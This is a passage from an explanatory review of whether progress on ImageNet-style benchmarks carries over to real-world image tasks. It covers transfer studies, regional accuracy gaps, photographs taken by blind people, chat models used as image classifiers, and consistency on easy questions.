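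CLIP's direct successors have improved most on the test sets that once seemed hardest. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the largest version of Perception Encoder scored about 16 points higher than CLIP had on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Progress on ImageNetV2 has been slower. Perception Encoder loses 5.2 points there from its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 6.1 for CLIP, and the two other large models in the comparison lose almost exactly the same amount. Baek and colleagues' line predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 75.4% for a network with Perception Encoder's ImageNet accuracy. Perception Encoder scored 80.2%, so its effective robustness is 4.8 points, slightly less than CLIP's 5.8.

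## Whether these tests predict performance in use

Gains on ImageNet carry over well to other collections of web photographs, but much less reliably to pictures taken for a practical purpose, such as identifying animals with camera traps or screening patients for eye disease. Developers still use harder test sets related to ImageNet to show that a new model is robust. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), for example, introduces models trained on social media data and reports record scores on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. People who want to use such a model for a practical task need to know whether these gains carry over to that task.

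### Transfer to other web photographs

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 networks on 12 other image collections, including collections of food, pets, cars, flowers, textures and scenes. Each collection has its own classes, so the networks had to be trained on it before they were tested, which is called transfer learning. The tests on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet did not require this extra training.

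Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on the new tasks. When the researchers trained only a new last layer, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 collections was 0.99. When they trained the whole network further, it was 0.96. For designs trained from scratch without ImageNet images, the correlation was still 0.55, or 0.86 on the larger collections.

But the 0.99 correlation depends on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues trained all 16 themselves with the same settings. When they tried networks published by others and trained only a new last layer, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including two common techniques for reducing overfitting. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but affected accuracy on the new tasks about as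 much as switching from the best network to the worst.

### Pictures collected for a purpose

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) later tested the same idea on a different kind of data. They pointed out that all 12 earlier collections came from the web, often from Flickr or Google searches, as ImageNet had. They chose six datasets that scientists, doctors or farming experts had put together for a specific task. They trained 19 networks on each one, from AlexNet to designs with 83% accuracy on ImageNet, and tuned the training settings extensively.

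Over this whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks. Among networks above 70%, most of this benefit disappeared. The table covers only these networks, with every score converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for each ten points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
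| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify 15 kinds of animal | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose diseased plants | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Scores can also stop rising because a task has little room for improvement. This probably happened with the satellite images, where most networks were already more than 99% accurate. It does not explain the eye scans, where the researchers raised scores by at least 3 points on the same scale by using larger images, extra data and more varied alterations of the training images. With these changes, ResNet-50 scored 89.6 and ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 89.0. The winning entry in the original Kaggle competition scored 93.6, so better methods existed, but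 choosing networks by their ImageNet scores was not a good way to find them.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested the networks only on camera-trap pictures from locations that also appeared in the training set. Their result therefore does not show how well the networks would do in new locations, a harder test that many conservationists would need.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ less than their correlations suggest. The 0.99 is a correlation with the average over 12 collections, which smooths out the peculiarities of each one, while the low values in the table are for single datasets and fewer than 19 networks. Averaging is not the whole explanation, because Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found a strong correlation when they repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the earlier study with their own methods. The small number of classes is also unlikely to explain the low correlations,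 since CIFAR-10 has only ten. The training sets in the two studies were similar in size, and the number of adjustable values in a network did not predict its results either.

They concluded that the source of the pictures probably matters most. A large model trained on enough of the web will have learned from images like those in any test set that comes from the web, but the web may not contain many images like a particular hospital's eye scans. The six datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 web collections were, as measured by the Fréchet distance, which Hendrycks and colleagues had applied to ImageNet-A.

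Training on a broader part of the web helped in some cases. A CLIP model, trained further on each task, beat all 19 networks on four of the six datasets, but it was also larger than they were. When Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt compared networks of the same design, CLIP's training data helped on the animal, protein and cassava leaf tasks but not consistently on the other three.

These results suggest that researchers may have spent years choosing designs that suit web photographs in general, which would be a broader kind of overfitting than tuning on test images. ImageNetV2 could not detect this because its photographs also come from Flickr, and neither could a hidden ImageNet test set. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt left open whether the field had over-optimised for ImageNet. The transfer results are consistent with that, but they could also have a simpler explanation, which is that features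 useful for recognising dogs and teapots are of limited use for grading eye scans.

### Household objects in different regions

Using the same classes rules out that second explanation. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 98 models on familiar objects photographed in homes around the world (*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, 2023). They used images from DollarStreet (38,000 images from 54 countries) and GeoDE (61,000 images from six regions). They matched the objects to ImageNet classes so they could run existing models without further training.

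Each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with 0.53 points on DollarStreet, compared with 1.18 on ImageNetV2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet. Richards and colleagues reported that progress on standard robustness tests had been more than 2.5 times as fast as progress on DollarStreet's household photographs. That ratio is partly due to the choice of tests, which include the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where web-trained models gain a great deal. With ImageNetV2 as the only standard test, the ratio is 2.2.

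Accuracy also varied by region. On DollarStreet, ResNets were on average 14.5 points more accurate on photographs from Europe than on those from Africa, and the gap for the best CLIP model was 17.0 points. On GeoDE, the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Earlier work found that both collections had consistent image quality and roughly balanced numbers of images per region, so differences in either are unlikely to explain the gaps.

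The paper also reports that the DollarStreet gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. This comparison overstates the trend for anyone choosing between reasonably good models, because a very weak model gets few photographs right anywhere and so cannot have a large regional gap. Accuracy in Africa improved as ImageNet accuracy rose, but accuracy in Europe improved almost twice as fast. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions.

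Neither larger networks nor larger training sets reduced the gap on DollarStreet. Of five training methods meant to improve robustness, only AugMix narrowed the gap on both collections, by 0.9 and 1.9 points. A small amount of suitable data narrowed it far more. The researchers retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on some of the DollarStreet photographs, then tested it on others and on GeoDE.

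| Vision transformer | DollarStreet accuracy | DollarStreet regional gap (points) | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE regional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 23.5% | 17.1 | 65.4% | 4.9 |
| After retraining the last layer | 76.8% | 5.5 | 77.0% | 1.6 |

Because the earlier layers stayed the same, the network must already have been extracting most of the information it needed. Part of the 53-point gain on DollarStreet probably comes from learning that collection's class names, which do not exactly match ImageNet's. That explanation is less convincing for the gain on GeoDE, a separate collection, because the network was not trained on any of its images.

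### Photographs taken by blind people

Some blind people photograph objects with their phones and send the pictures to remote helpers to find out what the objects are. They cannot check whether the picture is sharp or the object is in the frame, so their photographs differ from those that people choose to post on Flickr. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, built a test set called VizWiz-Classification from 8,900 such photographs.

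The researchers started with 39,189 photographs that already had five captions each. They kept those for which at least two captions named an ImageNet class, excluding dog breeds and other classes that ordinary people could not be expected to know. Three crowd workers then marked the objects in each picture, and the researchers kept labels that at least two workers chose. The final set covers 200 classes, and over a third of the photographs have more than one label.

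Across 100 models, accuracy was 15.7 to 42.3 points lower on VizWiz-Classification than on ImageNet. The best model, VOLO, scored 87.0% on ImageNet and 57.2% on VizWiz-Classification. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes and VizWiz-Classification includes only some of them. A prediction on VizWiz-Classification counted as correct if it matched any of the photograph's labels, so the drop does not come from models naming the "wrong" one of several labelled objects.

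Blur and bad framing explain only some of the drop in accuracy. Workers in an earlier project had recorded quality problems, most often poor framing, for 7,147 of the photographs. Models typically scored about 10 points lower on photographs with a recorded flaw than on clean ones. Even on the clean photographs, they typically scored about 32 points below their ImageNet accuracy.

| Problem | Photographs | Typical loss compared with clean photographs (points) |
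|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Object obscured | 169 | 17.5 |

The effect of quality may be somewhat larger than these figures, because about 2,000 photographs count as both clean and flawed. Two of the five workers were enough for either label. The figures for dark, bright and obscured pictures are also less certain because there are few of them.

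Artificially damaged images were a poor substitute for these photographs. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet pictures, and for each point that models gained on it, they gained only 0.56 points on the flawed VizWiz photographs. The 60 models with special robustness training scored on average just 0.1 points higher on VizWiz than the trend predicted from their ImageNet accuracy, while the ten with extra training data scored 3.7 points higher. Taori and colleagues had found much the same on other natural shifts.

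Newer models still have trouble with such pictures. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested how well vision-language models describe products for blind and low-vision users, and found that poor image quality reduced every model's performance. Nutrition facts panels and rounded labels on cans also caused difficulty.

### Chat models as classifiers

Many people now identify objects by showing a photograph to a chat model such as ChatGPT, a vision-language model that answers in free text. Early tests found that such models did poorly on ImageNet. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) asked ten chat models what images showed, in some tests giving them a list of all the class names. With the list, GPT-4 Turbo classified 60.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 74.8% for CLIP and 79.2% for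 a larger model of the same type.

The result was odd because some of these chat models contain CLIP. LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, uses CLIP as its vision network, but its smaller version named the right class for only 22.8% of the images when it had no list of classes to choose from. To find out where the information was lost, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the signals in LLaVA's last layer. The classifier was 77.1% accurate, so that layer still held most of the information LLaVA needed to identify the objects.

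LLaVA's low accuracy was partly due to how it produced its answers. Accuracy rose to 35.3% when the researchers calculated the probability LLaVA assigned to each of the 1,000 class names instead of having it generate text freely. Correcting for names that LLaVA rated as more probable regardless of the image raised accuracy to 47.6%.

They concluded that the main cause was training data. Chat models did best on classes that appeared often in their training data. After further training on ImageNet's labelled images, LLaVA reached 85.7% accuracy, about the same as CLIP with a retrained last layer. This training also raised a chat model's accuracy by 11.8 points on a new set of more complex questions about ImageNet objects.

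Other researchers reported that chat models were about as good as CLIP and similar models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traced the disagreement to differences in how each group asked the question and scored the answer.

Multiple-choice tests overstated the models' accuracy. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o matched the original label 99.6% of the time when it had four options and the three wrong ones were random. Its score fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when it had all 1,000 classes to choose from.

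Strict scoring, by contrast, lowered measured accuracy. Zhang, Unell and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact class name, but chat models sometimes answer with a name that is not on the list of classes. GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, a newer relative of LLaVA, for 26.8%. Kisel and colleagues replaced such answers with the listed class closest in meaning, as measured by a text network. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. Its accuracy reached 62.0% when it described the image without seeing the list and the researchers then matched its description to a class. Matching added only one percentage point for GPT-4o, which usually kept to the list.

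Wrong and missing labels affected GPT-4o more. Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 31,250 validation images in 625 classes, leaving out most of the animals that only experts can tell apart. The original label was wrong for about 10% of the images, another 4% showed no ImageNet class, and 38% showed more than one. The table gives each chat model's accuracy with whichever way of answering worked better for it, and the accuracy of three models of other types for comparison.

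| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | Chat model | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | Chat model | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Chat model | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Image-text matching, like CLIP | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |

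The new labels reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. The models trained on ImageNet's labels gained almost no accuracy, presumably because they had also learned patterns in how the images were labelled. On 1,894 images with a single new label that contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%.

Images with no valid label count as correct for every model in the new scores. Leaving them out would lower GPT-4o to about 81.6% and EVA-02 to 89.6%, so this choice hardly affects the comparison. A greater concern is that the people who relabelled the images could see existing models' predictions, which may have influenced them. The labels also still contain mistakes. When annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o's prediction differed from the new labels, they accepted the prediction, alone or alongside another label, about half the time.

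These scores probably understate what the best chat models could do by late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and problems with OpenAI's interface kept the researchers from testing GPT-5. The scores also cannot be compared directly with GPT-4 Turbo's 60.6%, which covered all 1,000 classes, including the difficult animals. But much of chat models' apparent weakness clearly came from flaws in the tests, and the same flaws would distort a comparison between any two chat models.

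### Easy questions, asked more than once

A classification score also does not measure whether a model will answer the same easy question correctly every time, which matters to anyone who relies on the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 18 models, several times each, 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, while some other questions use only text. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants.

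The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Their failures were mostly lapses, since the five models could solve every family when one success in several tries was enough.

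Some of the fall from about 97% to 86% is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score therefore reflects how a small error rate per question adds up for someone who asks many questions, not a separate defect.

Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly by looking for failures, as was done for ImageNet-A. They tried each original question four times on each of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This filter is much milder than the one for ImageNet-A, which kept only misclassified images. A question that all five models had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try would still pass the filter about 46% of the time.

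The filter nevertheless removed the questions that all five models always got right. The researchers also wanted questions on which a failure would seem absurd, and they took their first ideas from mistakes people shared on social media. As with ImageNet-A, the scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They are better evidence that models newer than those used in the filter still fail in this way, and that a model can solve a problem once and then fail on a close variant.

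Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends on how many questions involve images, so it does not by itself show that models are worse at interpreting images than text. Extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, which is more informative. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning for longer from that misreading may not correct the mistake.

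*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap between models and people on tasks such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of its 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. These problems require tracing and counting, so a low score is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise an object in a photograph.

Ordinary photographs are among the easier images for current chat models. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.2% on natural images, 54.7% on documents and 51.6% on software screenshots.
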